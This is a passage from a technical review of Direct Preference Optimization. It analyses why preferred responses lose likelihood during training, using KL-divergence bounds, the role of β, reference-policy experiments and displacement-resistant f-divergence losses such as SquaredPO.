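Under these assumptions the pairs do not constrain each other's margins. The total loss is a sum of separate terms, each of which approaches zero only as its own margin goes to infinity. Every global minimiser must therefore have an infinite margin on every pair, for any $\beta>0$. If the reference also gives every response a probability strictly between zero and one, the minimisers are exactly the policies that meet two conditions in the limit:

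- the dispreferred responses have zero total probability;
- each preferred response has a probability above zero.

The second condition is extremely weak. A policy can give each preferred response a probability of $10^{-9}$, put nearly all the remaining probability on text that is in none of the pairs, and still minimise the loss as well as a policy that produces only preferred responses. Changing $\beta$ does not remove such solutions. Fisch and colleagues note that it can slow the optimiser's approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change which solution the optimiser approaches.

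They argue that the setting is closer to practice than it looks, since real datasets have one or a few annotations per example and models have billions of parameters. The assumption that each response has its own parameter transfers least well. In a neural network, a change that affects one response affects many others, and this may steer training towards some minimisers over others. Developers also stop training long before any margin is infinite. The theorem shows that degenerate solutions are among the optima, but not that training finds them.

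When pairs share responses, a preferred response can be forced to lose all its probability in the limit. Suppose again that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$. Both DPO margins can go to infinity, but the second can do so only if $\pi(y_2)/\pi(y_3)$ approaches zero. Since $\pi(y_3)$ is at most one, $\pi(y_2)$ must also approach zero, even though $y_2$ beat $y_1$.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model to show that gradient descent can reach a degenerate solution. The model gives each token the same probability at every position. They train it on one pair of preferred and dispreferred responses of equal length, starting with all tokens equally likely. Each step raises a token's score in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the preferred response than in the dispreferred one.

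Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, and *accc* is preferred to *bccc*. Training raises the score of *a*, lowers that of *b* and leaves that of *c* unchanged. When the scores have reached +3, −3 and 0, the margin is 6 nats and the DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ is 0.44. The probability of *a* is now 0.95, so the model produces *aaaa* about 82 per cent of the time. Because the preferred response contains three copies of *c*, its log-likelihood has fallen by 4.8 nats.

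Their theorem shows that, in this model, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, though the probability itself can rise for a while. In the example, the probability is above its starting value when the scores are +0.3, −0.3 and 0, and it falls only later. A bag-of-words model is also much cruder than a language model, which can learn to prefer *a* in the first position without preferring it everywhere.

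### What preference accuracy measures

According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026), the loss controls contextual preference accuracy (CPA) across a population of comparisons, even if it does not control the likelihoods. CPA is the probability that, on a random comparison, the policy has raised the odds of the judge's preferred response over the other, relative to the reference. A comparison with unchanged odds counts as half.

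CPA measures how often $M$ is positive. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) similarly counts an error whenever the margin is not positive. Policies A and B do equally well on both measures.

Let $\mathcal L$ be the expected DPO loss and $\mathcal L^*$ the lowest expected loss that any predictor of the judges' choices could achieve. Write $P$ for the policy's CPA and $P^*$ for the highest achievable CPA. Wills and colleagues show that

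$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)}.$$

If the loss is within 0.005 of the best possible value, the accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. The inequality behind this bound is a standard result about logistic loss, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper's contribution at this step is to apply it to DPO.

The inequality's usefulness depends on $\mathcal L^*$, which a developer rarely knows. If judges agree 80 per cent of the time on every pair, $\mathcal L^*$ is 0.50, and a loss of 0.50 guarantees the best achievable accuracy, 80 per cent. If judges are unanimous, $\mathcal L^*$ is zero, and the same loss makes the right-hand side equal one, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

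The main new result concerns preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often. Under Bradley–Terry, A must then beat C 88 per cent of the time. If the true figure is 73 per cent, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three probabilities, even though the ranking is consistent. To measure the mismatch, Wills and colleagues add the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which gives zero when Bradley–Terry holds, and average the squares of these sums. When the mismatch is not zero and the preference probabilities and model scores are bounded, the expected loss stays above $\mathcal L^*$ however large the network is.

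These results do not determine the likelihood of either response. Wills and colleagues state that both responses may lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one, and they do not treat CPA as a measure of the quality of generated text. Their framework also assumes that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from one distribution, which does not hold when a strong model always writes one response and a weak model the other. The results on Bradley–Terry mismatch exclude preferences that are certain, so they do not cover the unanimous case, where DPO's optimal margin is infinite.

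## Must likelihoods fall on average when the data resemble the reference model?

A low loss does not determine the overall level of the two log-ratios, but the source of the responses can restrict it. If the responses come from the reference model, their average log-likelihood must fall whenever training changes the model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this fact in *From r to Q* to argue that we should expect likelihoods to fall under DPO. The argument is sound for the average over all responses, but applying it to the preferred ones requires further assumptions.

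### An average that cannot rise

Take one prompt and average the log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta(y)]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0.$$

This is the negative of the forward KL, so it is negative whenever the two models differ, and it stays negative when averaged over many prompts.

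The average log-likelihood falls because losing some probability lowers the logarithm more than gaining the same amount raises it. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses and training moves 0.2 of the probability from one to the other. The first goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and gains 0.34 nats, while the second goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and loses 0.51, so the average change is −0.09.

This argument doesn't depend on DPO. Training with every preference label reversed would also lower the average, and so would fine-tuning on unrelated text. We therefore can't use the identity to learn what is special about preference training.

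The corresponding average over the trained model's own responses is the reverse KL, which has the opposite sign. The two policies from the earlier three-response example show both averages:

| | Average Δ over the reference's responses | Average Δ over the trained model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Policy B (0.06, 0.02, 0.92) | −1.65 | +1.23 |

### How the change divides between the two responses

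Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the identity covers the average and doesn't by itself require the preferred responses to lose likelihood. We can say more if both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a judge labels them afterwards. Labelling doesn't change which two responses are in the pair, so $\Delta_w+\Delta_l$ averages $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Write $m$ for the average margin, which is the average of $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$. Solving the two equations gives

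$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w]=\frac m2-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_l]=-\frac m2-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The average log-likelihood of the dispreferred responses falls whenever the average margin is positive. The average for the preferred responses rises only if half the average margin exceeds the forward KL. For example, with an average margin of 6 nats and a forward KL of 5, the average log-likelihood falls by 2 nats for the preferred responses and by 8 for the dispreferred ones.

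There is also a limit on how far it can rise. Let $p$ be the distribution of the preferred responses, whatever their source. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ inside the average gives, when both divergences are finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\Delta(y)]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The upper limit measures how poorly the reference model fits the preferred responses, and so how much training can raise their likelihood. The trained model reaches this limit only if it reproduces $p$ exactly.

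When the preferred response is the better of two reference draws, its average log-likelihood can rise very little. A response can win only if it is one of the two draws, so its probability of being the winner, $p(y)$, is at most $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The largest possible average rise, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is therefore at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. More generally, if one response is always picked out of $N$ draws, the limit is $\log N$, or 3.4 nats for 30 draws. These limits apply to the log-likelihood of a whole response, so even 3.4 nats is tiny for a response of several hundred tokens. There is no corresponding limit on how far the average log-likelihood can fall.

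A worked example shows how the preferred average can rise and then fall. Suppose a prompt has very many possible responses and the judge ranks them consistently. Let $u$ be the share of reference responses that a response beats. Consider policies that multiply each reference probability by $e^{su}$ and renormalise, as the RLHF-optimal policy does for a reward proportional to $u$. The average value of $u$ is 2/3 for the winner of two draws and 1/3 for the loser, so the average margin is $s/3$.

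| $s$ | Average margin | Forward KL | Average $\Delta_w$ | Average $\Delta_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | +0.13 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.85 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.21 | −0.21 | −2.21 |
| 18 | 6.00 | 6.11 | −3.11 | −9.11 |

For small changes, the margin grows in proportion to $s$ and the KL grows in proportion to $s^2$, so the average change in the preferred responses' log-likelihood is positive at first. It returns to zero when the margin reaches about 1.5 nats and is negative beyond that. With $\beta=0.1$, a DPO loss of 0.6 requires an average margin of at least 2 nats. In this family of policies, the preferred responses are therefore less likely on average than at the start by the time the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.6.

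Other policies can reach a large margin without this fall, for instance by making a tiny share of the worst responses extremely improbable. So under the sampling assumption, the average likelihood of preferred responses doesn't have to fall, though it can't rise substantially.

Mouiche and Bahi's LLaMA-7B run on UltraFeedback raised the log-likelihood of held-out preferred responses by 1.13 nats on average, which is more than the limit of 0.69. This is possible because the limit assumes that the responses are sampled from the reference model, and other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses.

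### The effect of fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

If people or other models wrote the preferred responses, the average log-likelihood of those responses can have a lot of room to rise. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them reduces that room. The SFT loss, averaged over $p$, equals the entropy of $p$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The data fix the entropy, so SFT can reduce only the KL term. If SFT succeeded perfectly, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would equal $p$ and the average $\Delta_w$ after preference training would be $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which cannot be positive.

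The second step in Rafailov and colleagues' argument is that developers commonly fine-tune on the preferred responses before running DPO, as the original DPO paper recommended. A developer who does this should therefore expect the preferred likelihood to fall during DPO.

They tested the prediction by training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the Reddit summaries, with and without SFT beforehand. They tracked the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio and so has the same sign:

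- With SFT first, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin between them grew.
- Without SFT, the average implicit reward had little discernible trend, and that of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

They saw a similar contrast on a bin-picking dataset with Contrastive Preference Learning, a related method for general sequential decisions. Without SFT, the implicit rewards increased.

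We would expect these results if SFT leaves likelihoods no room to rise. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments also fit this explanation, since correct solutions lost more likelihood when the model had first been fine-tuned on them. But neither comparison isolates the cause, because forgetting, the explanation Guo and colleagues favour, would also cause a larger fall after SFT.

Real fine-tuning also leaves some room for the average log-likelihood of preferred responses to rise. If the fine-tuned model misfits the preferred distribution by only 0.05 nats per token, the log-likelihood of a 200-token response can still rise by up to 10 nats on average. The developer can't determine the size of this misfit from the SFT loss alone, because the loss also includes the unknown entropy of the data. A rise after SFT would therefore be consistent with the identity and would show that SFT had not matched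 the preferred distribution.

Rafailov and colleagues go further and conclude that, with this choice of reference, DPO will lower the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting. The identity supports only a fall in the average and doesn't show which responses gain probability.

### Differential information

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, look at the whole pattern of log-ratios as well as their sign. They treat training as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the trained policy as the posterior after learning some information $X$. They assume that $X$ is a property of the response itself, such as being safe or mathematically correct, and doesn't depend on which model produced the response. They also assume that both models give every response some positive probability. Starting from a uniform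 distribution over all strings and conditioning on $X$ then gives

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')},$$

which they call the Differential Information Distribution (DID). Its logarithm is $\Delta(y)$ plus a constant, so the DID contains the same information as the full set of log-ratios.

Their explanation of displacement relies on the entropy of the DID, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. They expect the DID to have low entropy when training sharpens the reference, concentrating probability on responses that were already likely, and higher entropy than the reference when training smooths the reference by spreading probability more broadly. Preferences about general helpfulness mix many criteria, so learning them should involve a high-entropy DID. Preferred responses usually lie near the peaks of the reference distribution, so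 smoothing tends to lower their likelihood.

This claim also assumes that the forward KL is bounded and that responses that are almost impossible under the reference remain negligible under both $\pi$ and the DID. Won and colleagues describe the link between entropy and smoothing as qualitative and say it needs a formal treatment. One difficulty is that an unchanged model has a ratio of one for every response, so its DID is uniform and has the highest possible entropy even though training has smoothed nothing.

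To test the explanation, they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, another instruction-following dataset. They estimated the entropy of the information in the preferences at 464 to 696 nats for UltraFeedback, depending on $\beta$, compared with about 374 nats for the reference model. For Magpie-Pro, the estimates were 694 to 882 nats, compared with 418. The preferred log-likelihood fell during DPO on both datasets, as the explanation predicts. Because both datasets had high estimated entropy, though, the test couldn't show whether displacement disappears when the entropy is low.

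Won and colleagues got some variation in entropy by designing another training method, DPO-PG. It follows the gradient that raises the likelihood of the preferred response, after removing any component that would also raise that of the dispreferred one. With Mistral 7B on a third dataset, Magpie-G27, the estimated DID entropy was 324 nats for DPO-PG and 421 to 651 for DPO. DPO-PG won 24.0 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of general instruction-following, while DPO won 25.4 to 30.0 per cent. DPO-PG did better on a set of eight question-answering benchmarks. Won and colleagues conclude that smoothing is part of learning to follow instructions well, not just a side effect. However, the two methods differ in their whole update rule, so we can't attribute the difference in performance to entropy alone.

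The entropy estimates for DPO itself fit the account less well. On Magpie-Pro they were 334, 376 and 426 nats, excluding one value flagged in the paper as a possible outlier. The first two are below the 418 nats estimated for the reference model, so by the entropy criterion those runs sharpened it, yet the preferred responses still lost likelihood.

The same paper contains a result that connects more directly with the forward KL. Suppose that the preferred responses come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the dispreferred ones come from another policy $\pi_l$, and some target policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

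$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Under this power law, the target differs from the reference in the same direction as the reference differs from the source of the dispreferred responses. Won and colleagues prove that DPO recovers $\pi^*$ given enough data to cover all responses. The revised version of their paper, *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), attributes the changes in log-likelihood during DPO to this power law.

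We can derive the direction of those changes at the optimum without using entropy. The preferred responses are drawn from the reference, so their average log-ratio is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is negative unless the target equals the reference. By the power law, $\pi_l$ gives extra weight to the responses with the lowest log-ratios, so the average for dispreferred responses is even lower. Both likelihoods fall on average, and the dispreferred one falls further.

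For example, suppose the reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), $\pi_l$ is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and $\beta=1$. The target is then about (0.68, 0.24, 0.08), and the average log-ratio is −0.09 for the preferred responses and −0.33 for the dispreferred ones. The DID has an entropy of 0.99 nats, compared with 1.03 for the reference. The preferred average falls even though the target is more concentrated than the reference, so displacement does not require smoothing.

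It is unclear how closely real preference data follow the power law. Won and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a synthetic setting with 32 possible responses, where they constructed $\pi_l$ to satisfy the law exactly. On real data, they compared DPO with a version that omits the reference policy from the reward, and found that DPO's responses scored higher under a separate reward model. This supports using a log-ratio, but it doesn't test whether the dispreferred responses came from a policy of the required form.

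### Fresh responses and training pairs

These results all concern averages over a whole distribution, so the likelihood of a single response can still rise or fall. In the last example, the probability of the most likely response rose from 0.5 to 0.68 while the average fell. Bounding how far the likelihood of one response can fall requires a different argument, based on a limit on the KL divergence.

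The identity also applies only to fresh responses, such as those in held-out pairs, and gives no guarantee about the training pairs once the model has trained on them. Suppose each of 10,000 prompts has one preferred response of 300 tokens, sampled from the reference, with a log-likelihood of −300. A model that memorised these responses could raise the log-likelihood of each by 100 nats. Each response would still have a probability of only $e^{-200}$, so the other responses to the same prompt would lose almost no probability. The average log-likelihood over the training set would rise by 100 nats, while the average over new samples from the reference would fall by an amount too small to measure.

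The way developers collect responses can also violate the sampling assumption. Many sample at a temperature below one, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. The responses then come from a sharper distribution than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and further sharpening during training can raise the average likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred responses. The formulas with $m/2$ also fail when developers keep the best and worst of several draws, because those two responses together are no longer distributed like ordinary samples. The $\log N$ limit on the preferred average still holds in that case.

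Such departures may explain why supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the likelihood of both correct and incorrect solutions, even though the model had written most of them. The average over fresh samples from the reference model can't have risen, so the measured solutions must have differed from such samples, whether through memorisation, the sampling settings or the choice of which solutions to keep.

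Even where the assumptions hold, a fall in the average log-likelihood of the reference model's responses isn't evidence of harm. The average would fall if the trained model started producing nonsense, but it would also fall if the model stopped making factual errors, because it would then assign less probability to the reference model's erroneous answers.

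## Does staying close to the reference model limit the fall?

DPO inherits its coefficient β from an objective that penalises the model for drifting away from the reference, but a larger β does not impose a strict limit on the KL divergence between them. Even a strict limit would do little to stop the likelihood of a single response from falling.

### What a KL limit allows for one response

Suppose a response has probability $q$ under the reference, and training lowers it to $p$. Of all the policies that do this, the one with the smallest reverse KL shares the lost probability among the other responses in proportion to their reference probabilities. Its reverse KL is

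$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

If the model never produces the response, $p=0$ and only $-\log(1-q)$ remains. Removing a response with a reference probability of 0.2 therefore requires a reverse KL of 0.22 nats. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.5, the figure is about $10^{-30}$ nats. Training could still remove any single response with a reference probability of up to 0.63 if the reverse KL were limited to one nat.

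Making a response very unlikely adds little to the reverse KL because this measure averages over the trained model's own responses, and a response that the model no longer produces adds nothing to that average. Making a rare response common increases the reverse KL much more. Raising the same 100-token response to a probability of 0.1 brings it to at least 6.6 nats.

The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it does register the loss. If it is at most $\kappa$, grouping all the other responses together gives

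$$q\,(-\Delta)+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \le\ \kappa.$$

The second term on the left is at least $(1-q)\log(1-q)$, which is never below $-q$. Dividing by $q$ and rearranging leaves

$$\Delta\ \ge\ -\frac{\kappa}{q}-1.$$

For Policy B in the earlier three-response example, the forward KL is 1.65 nats and both training responses have a reference probability of 0.4. Under the bound, neither response's log-probability can have fallen by more than 5.1 nats, and the actual falls were 1.90 and 3.00 nats. For the 100-token response, a forward KL of one nat gives a bound of about $10^{30}$ nats, which is too large to rule out any fall that could happen in practice.

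Both inequalities also apply to a set of responses, with $q$ as the total probability of the set. If half of the reference model's answers to a prompt are correct and the forward KL is at most 0.5 nats, the log of the total probability of correct answers can fall by at most 2 nats, so the total probability stays above 0.068. A KL limit can therefore protect a common kind of answer without protecting any particular wording.

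### What β controls

Even in the RLHF objective, β only sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy can move as far as the gain in reward outweighs that penalty. At the exact optimum of that objective, no response's log-probability falls by more than the range of the rewards divided by β. This bound does not carry over to DPO, which has no separate reward with a fixed range.

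In the DPO loss, β only multiplies the margin. Computing the loss requires no samples from the trained model and no average over its output. Policies A and B have reverse KLs of 0.10 and 1.23 nats but equal margins, so their DPO losses are the same at every β.

β determines how large the margin $M$ must become before the gradient fades. The weight on a pair drops to a tenth of its starting value when $M=2.94/\beta$, which is 29 nats for $\beta=0.1$ and 294 nats for $\beta=0.01$. A pair therefore continues to affect training for much longer when β is small.

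This may be why β behaves somewhat like a KL penalty in experiments. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on UltraFeedback with several values of β, starting from the initial checkpoint of Zephyr-7B. They drew 32 responses to each test prompt from the trained models and averaged the log-ratios to estimate the reverse KL. Larger values of β gave a smaller KL. They explain this by arguing that DPO gives the model little incentive to change the probability of responses that differ greatly from those in the training data. Fading gradients would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

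### Experiments with the strength of the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how β affects the quality of a model's answers. They trained fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives length-adjusted scores from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. Ranking accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

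| β | Mistral score | Tülu score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tülu ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4% | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tülu, well below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 used. Slightly smaller values did serious damage, but ranking accuracy kept improving. Tülu ranked 68 per cent of the pairs correctly at the setting where its output had degenerated. We would expect accuracy to rise, since a small β lets margins grow large enough to correct wrong rankings.

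Liu and colleagues compared the log-probability of each vocabulary token before and after training Mistral with DPO. Token probabilities generally fell, and a small group of tokens changed far more than the rest. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, fell most in probability. When β was smaller, it fell further and the outputs grew longer. At the best setting for Mistral, the average output was 75 per cent longer than before DPO.

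Every complete response contains this token once, so a fall in its probability lowers the likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred responses. If the fall were the same for both, it would cancel from the margin and leave the DPO loss unchanged. In these experiments it didn't cancel completely, because DPO also widened the difference between the token's log-probability in preferred and dispreferred responses.

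Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL constraint on whole sequences does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens. A rough calculation shows how weak even a genuine KL penalty would be. Suppose the reference would end its answer at some point with probability 0.9. A policy that never ends there adds $-\log 0.1$, or 2.3 nats, of reverse KL. With $\beta=0.01$, the RLHF objective subtracts 0.023 units of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would need to prefer the longer answer only 50.6 per cent of the time to offset this penalty.

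The reference policy still matters to the result. Liu and colleagues tried a version of the loss without a reference, using log-probabilities in place of log-ratios. With the best β for each method, this version scored 12.84 on Mistral and DPO scored 16.25. Its outputs were about twice as long as DPO's. The reference adds a fixed offset that makes every margin zero when training starts. Without this offset, the loss puts most of its weight on the pairs that the starting model ranks wrongly, often because of length.

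They also trained the same two starting models with a stronger model as the reference. Δ then no longer measures the change since the start of training, and the margins do not start at zero.

| Model trained | Own starting point as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

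These are the best scores over several values of β. Mistral did best with a reference from its own family, and Tülu, which descends from Llama 2, did best with a Llama reference. With the Mistral reference, Tülu scored lower than it had before DPO, and its output degenerated whenever β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the trained model to be useful, but they had no direct measure of resemblance.

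### A penalty on the training responses alone

Asadi and colleagues found another reason to doubt that DPO keeps the whole model close to its reference. The DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Let $S$ be the set of training responses to a prompt, usually just the preferred and dispreferred ones. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

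At the best policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. Adding probability to a training response changes the objective at the rate $r(y)-\beta(\Delta(y)+1)$. The rate grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, so both training responses keep some probability and their rates must be equal. Hence

$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)=\beta M.$$

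Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives exactly the DPO loss.

The penalty does not cover a response outside $S$, so adding probability there changes the objective at a rate equal to its reward. Let $\hat r$ be the highest reward of any outside response. A training response can keep its probability only if its own rate is at least $\hat r$, which means

$$\Delta(y)\ \le\ \frac{r(y)-\hat r}{\beta}-1.$$

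If some response outside the training pair has at least as high a reward as the training response $y$, the right-hand side is at most −1. The probability of $y$ must then end at or below $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/e$, about 37 per cent of its reference value. This applies to both the preferred and the dispreferred response. Asadi and colleagues consider the condition likely to hold, since any possible answer other than the two training responses could meet it.

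The −1 arises because the restricted penalty can be negative, which makes it a bonus. Each term $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is negative when a response has lost probability, and it is lowest at $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}/e$. In the full KL, the positive terms for responses that gain probability always outweigh the negative ones, but the restricted penalty omits those positive terms.

The three-response example shows the difference. Let the reference probabilities again be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and let $\beta=0.1$. Suppose the preferred response and the untrained third response have the same reward, and the dispreferred response has a reward 0.11 lower.

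| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third | $\Delta_w$ | $\Delta_l$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, full KL penalty | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.273 | +0.31 | −0.79 | 1.10 |
| Best policy, restricted penalty | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.804 | −1.00 | −2.10 | 1.10 |

The preferred response gains probability in one problem and loses it in the other, yet the margin and the DPO loss are identical. The derivation therefore shows that the loss is compatible with both a fall in the two likelihoods and a rise in the preferred one. Asadi and colleagues say that their result "hints at the underlying reason" for displacement, which is fair because the result suggests a reason without establishing it.

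They also report that the sum of the two log-ratios fell sharply in their DPO runs. This is consistent with displacement but does not establish it, since the sum would also fall if the preferred response's log-ratio rose by 1 nat and the dispreferred response's fell by 10.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the restricted problem's solution gives zero probability to every outside response whose reward is below the highest. A trained language model looks nothing like this. Nothing in ordinary DPO training would move all the probability on outside responses to the best one, because the loss contains no information about which one that is.

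### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on C2-DPO, ask whether a different measure of drift would avoid the fall. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad f(1)=0.$$

Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the reverse KL. Putting another f-divergence in the RLHF objective and repeating the DPO derivation gives the f-DPO loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024:

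$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

For the reverse KL, $f'(t)=\log t+1$. The ones cancel and the ordinary DPO loss remains.

The derivation does not work for every $f$. It compares the rates at which probability on each response improves the objective, and these rates must be equal only if the best policy gives both responses positive probability. Wang and colleagues had required $f$ to be convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that convexity is unnecessary and that, for a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when

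$$\lim_{t\to0^+}f'(t)=-\infty.$$

An infinitely steep slope at zero means that giving a response a tiny probability is always better than giving it none, whatever the rewards. The χ² divergence, with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, does not meet this condition because its slope at zero is −1. A large enough reward on other responses would make it optimal to drop a response completely.

They then repeat the C2-DPO argument, with the penalty again covering only the training responses. Suppose $f$ has a single lowest point at $t=c$, with $c$ no greater than one, and some outside response has at least as high a reward as the training response. If a policy gave the training response more than $c$ times its reference probability, moving the excess to that outside response would lower the penalty without lowering the average reward. The best policy must therefore satisfy

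$$\pi(y)\le c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

When $c$ is below one, training responses have to lose probability. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ "displacement-resistant" if its minimum lies at one or above, and they rank three losses by this criterion:

| Loss | $f(t)$ | $f'(t)$ | Minimum at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $t\log t$ | $\log t+1$ | 0.368 |
| χPO | $\tfrac12(t-1)^2+t\log t$ | $t+\log t$ | 0.567 |
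| SquaredPO | $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$ | $(\log t)/t$ | 1 |

χPO is the work of Huang and colleagues, who added $t\log t$ to the χ² divergence so that the derivation would go through. SquaredPO is Pipano and colleagues' own proposal, and its $f$ is not convex.

The result gives an upper limit on the probability of a training response. If the minimum is at one, the result no longer proves that this probability must fall, but it could still fall. Pipano and colleagues therefore present the criterion as necessary but not sufficient in their setting. Their theory also describes only optimal policies, not how a policy changes during training.

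### SquaredPO in training

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) for up to four epochs, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Both losses used $\beta=0.01$. According to *SquaredPO*, the conference slides by Pipano and colleagues, the trained models had these win rates against the reference model on validation prompts:

| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
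|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 ± 1.0% | 50.8 ± 0.7% |
| 2 | 45.0 ± 1.1% | 50.6 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 34.7 ± 1.3% | 51.0 ± 0.7% |

DPO did slightly better after one epoch, though the difference is within the reported uncertainty, and then became much worse than the model it had started from. SquaredPO held steady, but its win rate was barely above the 50 per cent that the reference model would score against itself, so it hardly improved on this task. On general benchmarks after one epoch, the losses performed almost equally well. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.6 per cent for DPO, 29.3 for χPO and 29.2 for SquaredPO.

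Preferred responses in the training set lost probability under both DPO and SquaredPO, but the falls were smaller under SquaredPO, and none were as extreme as the worst under DPO. The distribution of log-ratios kept moving down from epoch to epoch with DPO, while it stayed fairly stable with SquaredPO.

Pipano and colleagues also tracked individual responses to see whether the same ones kept losing probability, which an average cannot show. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch of their DPO run, 99.63 per cent lost more in each of the next three epochs. With SquaredPO the figure was 4.21 per cent.

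The pattern was weaker for Qwen2 0.5B Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, where 35.57 per cent of such responses fell in every later epoch with DPO and 1.64 per cent with SquaredPO. With DPO, 93.72 per cent fell again in the second epoch, but many stopped falling or recovered in the third.

### Does the position of the minimum matter?

The experiments agree with the ranking of DPO and SquaredPO, but the criterion has a flaw that makes it a poor explanation. Add $a(t-1)$ to $f$, for any number $a$. The full divergence changes by

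$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,a\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)=a(1-1)=0.$$

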